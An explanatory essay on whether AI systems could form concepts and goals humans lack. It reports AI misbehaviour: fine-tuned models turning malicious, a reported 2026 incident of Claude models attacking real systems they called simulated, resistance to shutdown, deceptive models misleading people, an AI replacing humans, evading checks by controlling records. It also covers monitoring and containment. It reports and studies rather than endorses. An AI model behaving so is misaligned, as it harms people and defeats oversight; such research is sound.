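Mathematics is also a field where we should expect a machine's results to be learnable. The models learned from human mathematics, worked on problems that people had posed, and had to write their answers in a language that people share. Several of these results have versions in Lean, a program that checks every step against fixed rules. Ramos and colleagues verified the Jacobian counterexample in a similar program, Isabelle, on the day the counterexample was announced. A proof in such a program can introduce a new concept only by defining it, directly or indirectly, in terms the program already has.

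Those terms come largely from people. Park describes how an attempt to put the unit distance result into Lean failed because nobody had yet added the necessary number theory to Lean's library. The automated system filled the gap with placeholders, which Lean accepted although they proved nothing. A second team succeeded, but only by assuming two of the deepest results without proof.

A definition in a shared language does not by itself give anyone the concept. A computer can check a million-step proof that no one could follow, just as anyone can replay AlphaZero's moves without knowing why it chose them. Pierucci and colleagues ask whether people will increasingly be able to verify results before they can understand them. They point to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how liquids and gases flow. About ten thousand AI agents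 worked on it and exchanged millions of messages, and OpenAI released the result with a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

A finished proof also omits most of the thinking that led to it. Human mathematicians rely on a sense of which approaches look promising, and little of this appears in what they publish. If a model has concepts that no human has, it may use them mostly while searching for a proof, and they may lead it to a construction that looks ordinary once it is written down. We can't tell from the proofs of 2026 whether this happened. Researchers would have to study the model's activations while it searched, and people outside the companies have only limited access to the most capable models.

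Park distinguishes a proof, which is a product, from understanding, which is a capacity that people develop over years of training. Machines may increasingly supply proofs, but people still have to develop the understanding. A theorem can likewise be new to everyone without giving anyone a new concept. A better sign of a new concept would be mathematicians using the idea behind a machine's construction to solve other problems on their own, much as the grandmasters had to find AlphaZero's moves in puzzles they had not seen before.

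## Could a learned goal attach to a concept with no human counterpart?

People gave AlphaZero the goal of winning at chess, and gave language models the goal of settling conjectures that mathematicians had posed. If any of these systems used concepts that humans lack, they used them to pursue goals that people understood. Some AI safety researchers worry that a trained system could also acquire a goal that makes sense only in terms of its own concepts. People might then be unable to say what the system was trying to achieve.

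A goal here is an outcome that a system's behaviour keeps steering towards when circumstances change. The worry rests on five premises:

1. Capable systems form machine-only concepts.
2. Whatever goals a system acquires in training, it holds them in terms of its own concepts.
3. The training data fit several candidate concepts.
4. Training can favour a candidate that no human has.
5. The candidates come apart in new situations, with consequences that matter.

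The first premise is plausible but unproven. Some concepts extracted from AlphaZero may be machine-only, but nobody has shown that the network uses them, and nobody has found a clear case in a language model. The argument doesn't require concepts that people could never learn, because people couldn't recognise a goal that depended on an undiscovered concept until somebody discovered the concept.

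### Goals and models of the world

The case for the second premise starts from human goals. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth points out that people mostly care about things they infer, not about what reaches their eyes and ears. They want other people to be happy, not just to look happy, and they care about strangers they will never meet. Wentworth models a person as choosing actions to maximise

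E[u(X)]

where X stands for quantities in the person's model of the world, such as whether a certain stranger is happy, u says how good each possible state of those quantities is, and E is the average over everything the person thinks might be true. Quantities like these are latent variables, which a person can only infer.

A latent variable may not correspond to anything outside the model. Someone who believes in ghosts may want them to be happy, but a helper who knows there are no ghosts can't fulfil that wish. Other latent variables, such as those for trees, have counterparts that even a very different mind could recognise. The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, a given latent variable corresponds to in the world or in someone else's model.

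Wentworth worries about a machine that tries to serve human values without having the right variables. Suppose it asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds. People rank a world low if they notice mass graves in the news, so the machine may learn to keep massacres out of the news instead of preventing them. The second premise raises the reverse problem. If a machine's goal depends on latent variables in its model, people may have no matching variables, and their best description of the goal may be as inaccurate as the machine's description of human values.

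A central topic of *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, is how badly an AI's model of the world can fail to match a person's. The report describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A person's model has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The AI's model might instead record what is at every point in space. Translation is easy in this case, because one only has to find the points where the diamond is and check whether they lie in the vault or in the bag.

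Christiano and colleagues describe harder mismatches between ontologies, the sets of things and properties that models contain. A machine might predict events from principles about how ideas spread through a society, without representing what any individual believes or wants. If its goal concerned a quantity in those principles, the goal might not involve individual people's wishes at all. Christiano and colleagues worry most about "messy" mismatches, where the machine's way of thinking is neither more detailed nor more general than ours and may not contain anything we would recognise as an abstraction. They think some of what happens inside large language models may already be like this. Their report is about getting honest answers from an AI, but an AI's goals would be just as hard to translate as its answers.

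A goal can also lose its meaning when a system improves its model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, and then it can't tell which states satisfy its goal until it translates the goal into the new model's terms.

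In de Blanc's worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that the corridor has five. De Blanc's method looks for the translation between the old and new models that best lets each simulate the other. The value of a new position is the average value of the old positions it might correspond to, weighted by probability. The right-hand end of the new corridor gets a value of 1 and every other position gets 0, as common sense suggests.

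The result is less clear-cut if the agent wants to stand in the second position from the left. The same translation gives the second of the five positions a value of 1, but it gives the middle one about 0.5, because that position might correspond to either of the old middle positions. The agent can see when it is at an end of the corridor, which fixes the translation there, but the middle positions all look alike. A goal that depends on things nobody can observe directly may become similarly ambiguous when the model changes.

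Even if training gives a system a goal based on human concepts, the system could later acquire one based on a concept humans lack. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* describes a system that has a safety rule about human beings but later stops believing that human beings exist. It is unclear what the rule would then require.

The second premise has exceptions. De Blanc notes that a goal can refer directly to an agent's inputs, such as the number in its reward channel, and that these inputs stay the same when the agent's model changes. People could easily describe such a goal. A simple network may also have only habits rather than goals. But a system that plans by predicting the consequences of its actions can only aim at consequences it represents, so the second premise is hard to deny for such systems.

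### Several goals that fit the same training

The best-known evidence for the third premise comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and skilfully travelled to the end of the level.

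The agent was meant to learn "get the coin", but "get to the right-hand end" fitted its training equally well, and it learned that instead. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system competently pursues an unintended goal that also fitted its training. Because the definition requires competence, Di Langosco and colleagues count an agent that dies or gets stuck separately, as a capability failure.

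An agent can reach the intended goal without having learned to pursue it. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59% of levels after the coin had moved, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

The two goals never conflicted in the original CoinRun training, but a rare conflict can go unnoticed too. Suppose that two candidate concepts disagree in 1 of 10,000 situations, and that training consists of 1,000 episodes, each a random situation. The probability that training contains no disagreement is

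(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

About 90% of the time, training would provide no way to distinguish the two concepts. Suppose the system is then used in new situations where the concepts disagree in one episode out of five. They would be expected to disagree in about 200 of the next 1,000 episodes, and the chance of no disagreement in the first ten would be only 11%.

More training helps if it comes from the same kind of situation:

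| Training episodes | Chance of no disagreement |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% |

Current systems train on far more than 1,000 episodes, which rules out many candidates. But for any amount of training, some candidates could disagree too rarely to be told apart. With a million episodes, a pair that disagrees in one of every ten million situations has about a 90% chance of never disagreeing during training. More training also doesn't limit how often the candidates disagree once the situations change. Even a disagreement that occurs in training helps only if the feedback favours the intended concept.

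The variety of training data can matter more than its quantity. In a replication of the CoinRun experiment, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing the coin at random within the last fifth of each training level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere in a level, including places where it had never seen one. This is encouraging because the agent learned the concept its trainers had in mind. But the researchers knew to vary the coin's position. If the unintended concept were one that no human had, they could find the right feature to vary only by luck.

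Training on human judgements adds another candidate. Christiano and colleagues imagine training the vault's AI to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using cases that people can check. The AI could answer by translating what it knows into human terms, or by predicting what a person would believe after watching the video. Both methods give the same answers in training as long as people make no mistakes. If they do, training favours the second method, because it reproduces their mistakes. The methods also give different answers when a thief leaves a convincing fake, because a person watching the video would believe the diamond was still there.

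The third premise is therefore well supported, but the rival in each of these examples is a concept people can describe, such as "reach the right-hand end" or "say what a person would believe". The argument needs a further reason to think that a learned goal could attach to a machine-only concept rather than to the intended concept or any rival that people can describe.

### Would training favour a machine-only concept?

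AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expects machine concepts to be very unlike ours. In a passage that Wentworth quotes in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky calls AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and says that the contents of the language model GPT-3 would probably not translate into human thinking even if we could read them. By Wentworth's account, Yudkowsky expects AI systems' concepts to become more alien as the systems become more powerful.

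Wentworth thinks this one disagreement explains most of the difference between his predictions and Yudkowsky's. If human concepts can't be faithfully translated into a powerful AI's terms, the AI can't reliably follow instructions, because it can't represent what the words mean. The natural abstraction hypothesis implies that most human concepts do translate, in which case many approaches to AI safety might work. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky's side a probability of about 10–20%.

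A translation could also exist but be very long, which Wentworth considers the more realistic version of the problem. A long translation could lead training to favour a machine-only concept that is shorter to specify. Suppose the intended human concept takes 30 bits to specify in the machine's terms and a machine-only alternative takes 20. In a standard mathematical model of simplicity, each extra bit halves a concept's starting probability. The machine-only concept then starts out 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as probable as the human one, and this ratio stays the same if nothing in the training distinguishes them. Real training follows this rule only loosely, but it tends to favour solutions that a network can express simply.

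The same arithmetic favours the human concept if it is the shorter one, so the outcome depends heavily on which concepts are simple for the machine. Yudkowsky's reply to Wentworth suggests that this differs from concept to concept. Yudkowsky would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI, because electrons are part of the environment that it has to predict. But an AI may not share concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings. People have the concept of something being easy to understand because understanding takes them effort, but an AI might have nothing like effort. It might instead sort problems by which of seven methods solves them. Yudkowsky thinks that human values, and an AI's willingness to accept correction, depend heavily on concepts of this kind.

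*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that more capable systems will keep human-like concepts for everyday things like dogs and tables, since there may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people already use. Concepts in physics and mathematics are much more likely to become alien, because people keep replacing them with better ones. Concepts invented for a special purpose, such as PAWN in chess, are also much more likely to become alien. By this reasoning, a goal about diamonds would be fairly safe, and a goal about "useful scientific progress" much less so.

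The opposing case is strongest for systems that learn from human text. *Best arguments against the Natural Abstractions Hypothesis applying to human values?* argues that values such as fairness and kindness are as much a part of such a system's environment as trees are of a forest animal's. So much of what people write depends on these values that it is hard to imagine a simpler set of concepts predicting the text equally well. A concept like "pretend to be honourable while gaining power" also appears less often than plain honour, so it is unclear why training would prefer it.

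However, a system can have a concept without having a goal that involves it, just as a detective can understand a murderer's motives without sharing them. One commenter on Wentworth's post expects AI systems to represent human values quite explicitly, since this would help them predict people, but sees little reason for those representations to shape the systems' own goals.

### Goals borrowed from human characters

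*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a reason why a language model's goals might attach to human concepts. A language model has to predict the words of many kinds of people and fictional characters, so it learns to simulate them. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. On this account, the Assistant's goals are like those of a character in a story, so they consist of traits that people have already written about. Reusing a character is probably easier than building a new source of goals, much as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers.

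Some surprising experiments fit this model. When researchers trained language models to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, the models also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. These behaviors have no obvious technical connection, but a person who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. When the training requests openly asked for insecure code, the models learned to write the same code without becoming malicious in general, just as a person who writes insecure code on request is only being helpful.

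Researchers also found a feature inside OpenAI's GPT-4o that strongly controls this kind of malice and is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Marks and colleagues therefore expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, rather than from drives that nobody can understand.

Even so, Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a system's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. Their evidence could be biased, because the features that a model reuses from human text may be the easiest to interpret. In one comparison, fewer than 1% of features were specific to the model after its later training, but a method that mostly finds interpretable features could miss others. Marks and colleagues note that networks like AlphaZero learned to pursue a goal with no human characters to draw on, so reinforcement learning can produce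 goal-directed behaviour without a persona. They think much more reinforcement learning could weaken their account, although they saw no sign of this in 2025, when such training grew substantially.

A goal can also belong to the system rather than to any of its characters. Marks and colleagues imagine training a model to keep users engaged. It might learn to switch between characters until one of them holds the user's attention, even though no character has that goal. They expect that people could predict the goal of a simple mechanism like this from how the model was trained. So people may still be able to describe a goal that doesn't come from a character.

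The hardest case for the persona model is a system that knows far more than any character in its training data. According to *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a superintelligent system would need concepts that no such character had. A kind character from 2026 has no opinion about acts that only those concepts can describe, much as a medieval thinker had none about genetic engineering. The system would have to extend its idea of kindness to the new acts, and further training on mathematics and programming might lead it to extend that idea differently than people would. A commenter objects that people who made themselves far more intelligent would face the same problem, since they would have no examples to follow either. Another commenter thinks motives established early in training would mostly persist.

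For language models, the fourth premise seems most likely to come true in this way. The goal would begin as a human concept and keep its meaning in familiar cases, and only its extension to new cases would depend on machine-only concepts. De Blanc's agent faces the same difficulty when it changes its model. This possibility is less drastic than the one Yudkowsky describes, because the system would share our judgements wherever we had any.

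Pierucci and colleagues suggest another way, based on the private codes that agents can develop when they train to cooperate. In some experiments, the way agents communicated also changed how they represented their surroundings. Agents could therefore come to share concepts that no human has. This is still a hypothesis, and even if it is right, the agents might use such concepts only to coordinate, as AlphaZero uses its concepts to win.

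### How a rare disagreement becomes a common one

Many disagreements between an AI system and a person about how to classify something are harmless. If a household robot classifies a dish as a bowl and its owner considers it a cup, at worst the robot puts it in the wrong cupboard. The fifth premise requires disagreements that are both common and serious, and a system that searches for the best way to reach its goal can make them common.

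Take the two concepts that disagree in 1 of 10,000 situations. If they disagree about plans at the same rate, a system that considers 100,000 plans has a 99.995% chance of considering at least one on which they disagree. Suppose one such plan scores 12 on the machine's concept and 0 on ours, while the other plans score between 0 and 10 on both. A system that picks the plan with the highest score on the machine's concept will choose that one. The search will therefore almost always find a disagreement that was too rare to show up in 1,000 training episodes.

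Something similar happened to the Go program KataGo. An opponent trained to beat it learned to create the rare ring-shaped groups that KataGo misjudges. A system that planned towards a faulty concept would search for such exceptions itself, without an opponent.

Wentworth gives an extreme example. An AI might want to keep humans around, but its concept of "human" might include things that we would never call human and that use fewer resources than we do. The AI would then have a reason to replace us with them. This scenario assumes a very powerful AI, a bad mismatch between its concept and ours, and nobody able to intervene, so the fifth premise depends on how much power people give such systems as well as on their concepts.

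### Do all known goals have human names because of how we look?

Nobody has yet found an AI system with a goal that people cannot describe. AlphaZero is the best source of evidence that AI systems form concepts humans lack, but the rules of chess fixed its goal, and any unusual concepts it has only help it to win. Evidence that AI systems form such concepts is therefore not evidence that a learned goal could attach to one.

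AlphaZero does suggest how a means to a goal could become the goal itself, though. In practice, it chooses moves that lead to positions its network rates highly, and only the results of its training games keep those ratings tied to winning. Many things people want from AI have no final result like a win or a loss. If a system had to learn from examples what counts as a good outcome, its learned estimate might be its only goal, and any concepts in that estimate that humans lack would be part of the goal.

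Known cases of goal misgeneralization are easy to describe partly because researchers designed them that way. In CoinRun, Di Langosco and colleagues tested for two goals they could already name, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level, by moving the coin to see which one the agent pursued. An agent with some third goal might do neither, which would look like a failure of capability. Even "get to the right-hand end" is only the simplest description of what the agent did. "Keep going until you reach a wall like the one beside the coin" might fit equally well, and moving the coin can't show which of the two the agent learned.

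The systems themselves are part of the explanation too. A CoinRun level contains little besides enemies, obstacles, walls and a coin, so there isn't much for a strange concept to be about. The results of the experiments on insecure code are harder to attribute to how researchers looked. Nobody had designed those experiments to produce general malice, yet the models changed in a way that people could explain in terms of character, when they could have changed in ways that made no sense to people. This is evidence that language models generalise in human-like ways, at least at their current level of ability.

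Pierucci and colleagues worry that safety tests have the same blind spot as the CoinRun experiments. Developers test for dangers that people have already defined, such as deception, flattery and power-seeking. A system could pass all of these tests and still act on a distinction that none of them covers. Even when a test catches bad behaviour, people may misidentify the reason for it. If a system resists being switched off, they may call this self-preservation, but the system might be responding to some combination of oversight, uncertainty and unfinished work that we have no word for.

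Pierucci and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an incident from 2026. Anthropic had told several Claude models that they were in a simulated network without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up let them reach, and attack, real systems. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it wasn't. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not reliably stop the attacks, and Anthropic warned against inferring what Claude believed from what it wrote. Pierucci and colleagues conclude that a readable explanation may leave out whatever guided the behaviour, though they don't claim that a machine-only concept was involved in this case.

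People can sometimes notice that something is wrong without being able to name the AI's goal. Anyone who counted the coins could see that the CoinRun agent was failing, even without knowing what goal it had learned. Tests of outcomes can therefore catch some harmful goals that nobody can describe, as long as the tests include the situations where the harm occurs and people can recognise it. Such tests would miss the swap if the AI let a thief replace the diamond with a fake that looked the same on camera.

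## How can people study a concept they do not have?

A goal built on an unfamiliar concept would be less worrying if people could study the concept. In *Alignment and Interpretability*, a talk that covered the grandmaster study, Kim (2023) described three obstacles. It is hard to know whether a machine has more knowledge than people do, who the best human pupil would be, and whether the pupil has learned anything new. These questions are unusually easy to answer in chess, because games show who is stronger, ratings identify the best players, and puzzles can test what they have learned. They are harder to answer in medicine, where even good doctors disagree with each other.

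Researchers have proposed three ways to study concepts that humans lack, for use beyond chess. One is to give the concept a new word, which requires examples of it. Another is to study the concept's effects inside the network, which requires access to the network's activations. The third is to have the model teach the concept, which requires the model's cooperation.

### A new word

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and machines need new shared words. Researchers at OpenAI found a single activation that tracked whether a text was positive, and named it the "sentiment neuron". A made-up name would have reminded people that the network's distinction may differ from ours. Words are also easier to reuse than long descriptions. English speakers can turn "house" into "houseboat" or "courthouse", but they couldn't do the same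 with a paragraph about buildings. Hewitt et al. accept, however, that people can refer to a concept without understanding it.

A language model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before the first layer. To add a word, the researchers create one new token and train only its embedding, leaving every other number in the model fixed. Prompts without the new word therefore get exactly the same treatment as before. Each training prompt contains the word and comes with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training looks for the embedding that minimises

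−log σ(β(c − r)) − log σ(βc)

Here c is how much the log-probability of the preferred answer has risen since training began, r is the same for the rejected answer, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β is 0.2. At the start, c and r are both 0 and the loss is 1.39. If c rises to 5 and r falls to −5, the loss drops to 0.44. If c falls to −5 and r to −15, the gap between c and r is still 10, but the loss is 1.44 because the second term penalizes making the preferred answer less likely. In early experiments without that term, both answers became less likely and the model's text deteriorated.

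Hewitt and colleagues tested the method on Gemma, a small language model from Google. When they asked in ordinary English for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words, none of Gemma's answers were the right length. When they replaced "ensure" in the request with a trained word, many more were.

A second word stood for diversity. The researchers asked Gemma to guess a whole number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find the right number within ten guesses 69% of the time. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses would succeed only about 20% of the time. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied, although the training examples were ordinary requests for a different answer, not number games.

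These experiments taught the machine two human concepts, length and diversity. That is easier than learning a concept from the machine, because people knew what they wanted and could supply examples of it. The researchers also tried the harder direction by training a word on answers that Gemma itself had scored highly or poorly. They then used this word in place of "good" in requests for "extremely good" and "extremely not good" answers. Gemma scored the resulting answers 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5 on average, respectively. The "good" answer they examined was effusive, and the "not good" one was a refusal to give a recipe for tiramisu. People can learn something about Gemma's standards from this, but they could easily put it into words.

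To train a word for a concept that only a machine has, researchers would first need examples of it. In chess, they can find such examples using the vectors extracted from AlphaZero. But if a vector mixes several unrelated patterns, a word trained on its examples will mix them too.

### Can the model explain the word?

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a newer Gemma model words for seven properties of answers, such as being short, flattering or deliberately wrong. They then asked the model what the words meant. Nothing in the training described the words, yet the model defined the one for wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

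To check such explanations, the researchers put them into the prompt in place of the word. They measured how far each one moved the model from its usual behaviour (0%) towards that of the training examples (100%):

| In the prompt | Average over seven properties |
|---|---|
| The new word | 92% |
| A long description | 83% |
| The model's best synonym | 39% |
| The model's first synonym | 25% |

The test measures an explanation's effect, which can differ from its accuracy. For wrong answers, the long description reached 127%, more than the word itself. That description was an instruction to reply with a random word or a string of characters. Such replies are certainly wrong, but they poorly reflect what the training examples had in common.

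An explanation can also work for machines but not for people. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word it had learned for single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger model, fell from 37 to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a "machine-only synonym". People already have the concept behind it, brevity, but they would not expect the association with "lack" that the two models share.

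One experiment came closer to studying a machine's own concept. The researchers trained a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer, a property that people can't easily judge by reading. Gemma succeeded 67% of the time with the word and only 28% when given five examples instead. But when the researchers used a word for short answers, 72% of the results were also more probable than the reference, so brevity may account for much of the unfamiliar property. It probably doesn't account for all of it, because when they asked for answers that were both probable and full of numbers, 24% were probable and only 4% were short.

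An ordinary instruction in English often works as well as a new word. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, taught Mistral 7B one new word for answers under 50 words and another for answers suited to children. The word for short answers scored 95.5%, and an ordinary instruction scored 94.8%. For children's answers, the instruction did better, at 85.7% against 69.2%. When the researchers asked the model about the second word, it sometimes produced other made-up words, such as "Poornessily". They suspect that these were failed attempts to produce the new word itself, which had never appeared in the answers the model trained on. If so, the made-up words are not evidence of an alien concept.

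A good description may also depend little on the trained token. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained tokens to help a model find objects in unusual images, such as medical scans. With the tokens in place, the model described the objects, and the researchers condensed its descriptions into a written instruction. That instruction scored 12.5 on a 100-point measure of accuracy, compared with 12.2 for one produced the same way without the tokens. The tokens themselves scored more than 14, so most of the improvement they provided was lost in the written instruction.

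A word that controls a model's answers may not give the model a concept it can use in other ways. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) tested whether models could recognise which answers fitted a word. Words trained only on requests of the form "Give me a … answer" failed this test in 11 of 12 cases. Words trained with questions, such as which of two answers fitted better, generally passed. Anyone who wants to discuss an unfamiliar concept with a model would need the second kind of word.

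### Finding a structure before asking what it means

Pierucci and colleagues would start inside the network and leave the question of meaning until later. Researchers might be able to say where a pattern occurs, when it is active and what happens when they alter it, without being able to say what it represents. Pierucci and colleagues set three criteria for a candidate:

- Researchers can find the same structure repeatedly in a defined range of situations.
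- Altering it changes the model's computation or behaviour.
- Attempts to interpret it give weak or inconsistent results, even though the structure itself is stable.

The second criterion needs careful controls, because almost any large disturbance will change a model's output. Researchers should compare the effect of altering the candidate structure with the effect of altering random directions by the same amount, check that the text stays fluent, and repeat the test with different prompts. To remove the structure, they must also decide what to replace it with. Setting its activation to zero may not remove it, because zero may be a meaningful value.

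Testing on fresh data guards against lucky finds. If researchers examine 1,000 meaningless candidates and each has a 1% chance of passing, about ten will pass. A second, independent test with the same pass rate would leave an average of 0.1. The researchers must also choose which effect to measure beforehand. It can be an odd one, such as whether the first and fifteenth words of an answer both contain the letter "a".

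Pierucci and colleagues suggest using a Bayes factor to express the strength of the evidence:

BF = P(results | specific effect) / P(results | general disturbance)

Suppose altering a random direction produces the chosen effect in half of all prompts, and altering the candidate direction produces it in eight out of ten. If the researchers had predicted a rate of 80%, the Bayes factor is (0.8⁸ × 0.2²) / 0.5¹⁰, or about 6.9. If they had considered every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, the factor is about 2.1. They therefore have to choose their hypotheses before they see the results.

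Researchers can also map how the structure relates to others, for example by checking which ones lie close to it. If an operation on two structures seems to produce a third, they can test whether the same relation holds in new situations. The map could be accurate and useful even if nobody knew what the structures meant.

The third criterion is the hardest to apply. Networks can store several features in overlapping directions, so a single direction might respond to both legal exceptions and cake recipes. It would recur and affect the model's answers, and no single label would fit it, even though both concepts are familiar. Researchers would need to check whether they can separate the parts and alter each one alone. Whether anyone finds a label also depends on who is looking, as in the case of the network that added numbers by Fourier analysis.

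Testing what people can do would be more informative than searching for labels. Researchers could show experts a few inputs that activate the structure and a few that don't, then ask them to sort new ones without feedback. If the experts did well immediately, they probably had the concept already, even if they had no name for it. If they succeeded only after long practice with feedback, they had probably learned something new. If they still failed, the concept might be unlearnable, or the teaching might have been poor.

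The best evidence for a machine-only concept would be a structure that passes the controls, does not split into familiar parts, and is active in situations that experts cannot at first identify. The claim would be weaker if a short description in ordinary terms let people predict when the structure is active in new cases, or if altering random directions had the same effects as altering the structure.

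### The model as a teacher

Sorting examples is a slow way to learn, and the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles could not ask it questions. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models should actively help people understand them. Over a long conversation, the model would infer what a person knows and finds confusing, and use this to decide what to explain next. The person would gradually learn how the model works.

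One proposal describes a hypothetical version of AlphaZero that can hold a conversation. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It could then introduce a concept under a label such as "super_chess_37" and set puzzles slightly too hard for the player to solve alone. The player could also ask why a natural move fails.

The proposal assumes that the model is cooperative. Kim and colleagues accept that a deceptive model could mislead the people it teaches, and that inspecting the network directly may be better when the stakes are high. They also suggest combining the two approaches by questioning a model while altering its activations, much as surgeons talk to patients during some brain operations. Researchers would have reason to doubt the model's account of a feature if it didn't match what happened when they switched the feature off.

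Even a cooperative model may be unable to explain its own behavior accurately. Kim and colleagues note that models have little insight into why they do some things well and others badly. A version of AlphaZero that could talk might choose a brilliant move and then give a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with the choice.

Researchers can check what a pupil has learned by asking for predictions. For example, after teaching a chess player super_chess_37, they can ask whether the concept applies in a new position. If they have no reliable way to determine the right answer, they can measure something the concept should improve, such as the player's rating.

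Every conversation is different, which makes such experiments expensive and hard to repeat. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest using language models in place of some human pupils during development. This could be badly misleading for concepts that only machines have, because a model might already share the teacher's concept or respond to explanations that mean nothing to people. For example, Gemini reacted to "lack" much as Gemma did, so as a pupil it would have seemed to understand an explanation that would baffle most humans.

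### What could this do about an unfamiliar goal?

Training a new word is a poor way to detect a goal that nobody has noticed, because researchers would already need examples of the goal. A conversation could reveal the goal only if the model knew about it and was honest. The search that Pierucci and colleagues propose needs neither examples nor the model's own account, so it seems the most promising way to detect such a goal.

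However, a structure can affect behaviour without being part of a goal, as a belief that it is raining does. To tell the difference, researchers could measure the structure's activation. If the system keeps choosing actions that it expects to raise this activation, and finds another way to raise it when researchers block the first, the structure probably represents something the system is aiming for.

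Researchers could then predict the system's choices by comparing how strongly each option activates the structure. A new word might make this easier, since people could ask the system which of two plans fits the word better. They would have to check its answers against its choices, in case it was mistaken or dishonest.

Judging whether the goal is acceptable is harder. Suppose an AI that helps run a hospital always recommends the plan that most strongly activates some unfamiliar structure, and so far those plans have all been good for patients. Doctors might be able to predict its next recommendation perfectly and still not know whether it is pursuing patients' health or something that has only coincided with health until now. Someone who understood the concept could think of cases where pursuing one would not achieve the other, as researchers did when they moved the coin in CoinRun. Without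 that understanding, the doctors would find such a case only by chance.

Doctors can safely prescribe drugs that work for unknown reasons because trials measure results that people care about, such as survival. The same approach could work for the hospital AI as long as its results are visible and its mistakes are reversible. But unlike a drug, the AI searches for plans, so it may find the rare ones that harm patients. It might also control the records that doctors use to check its work.

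Pierucci and colleagues suggest that people may sometimes have to contain and control such systems before they understand them. The hospital could let the AI recommend only treatments whose effects doctors can check independently. This would limit the harm from a goal nobody understood, but it could also rule out the treatments for which a concept unknown to doctors would be most valuable.
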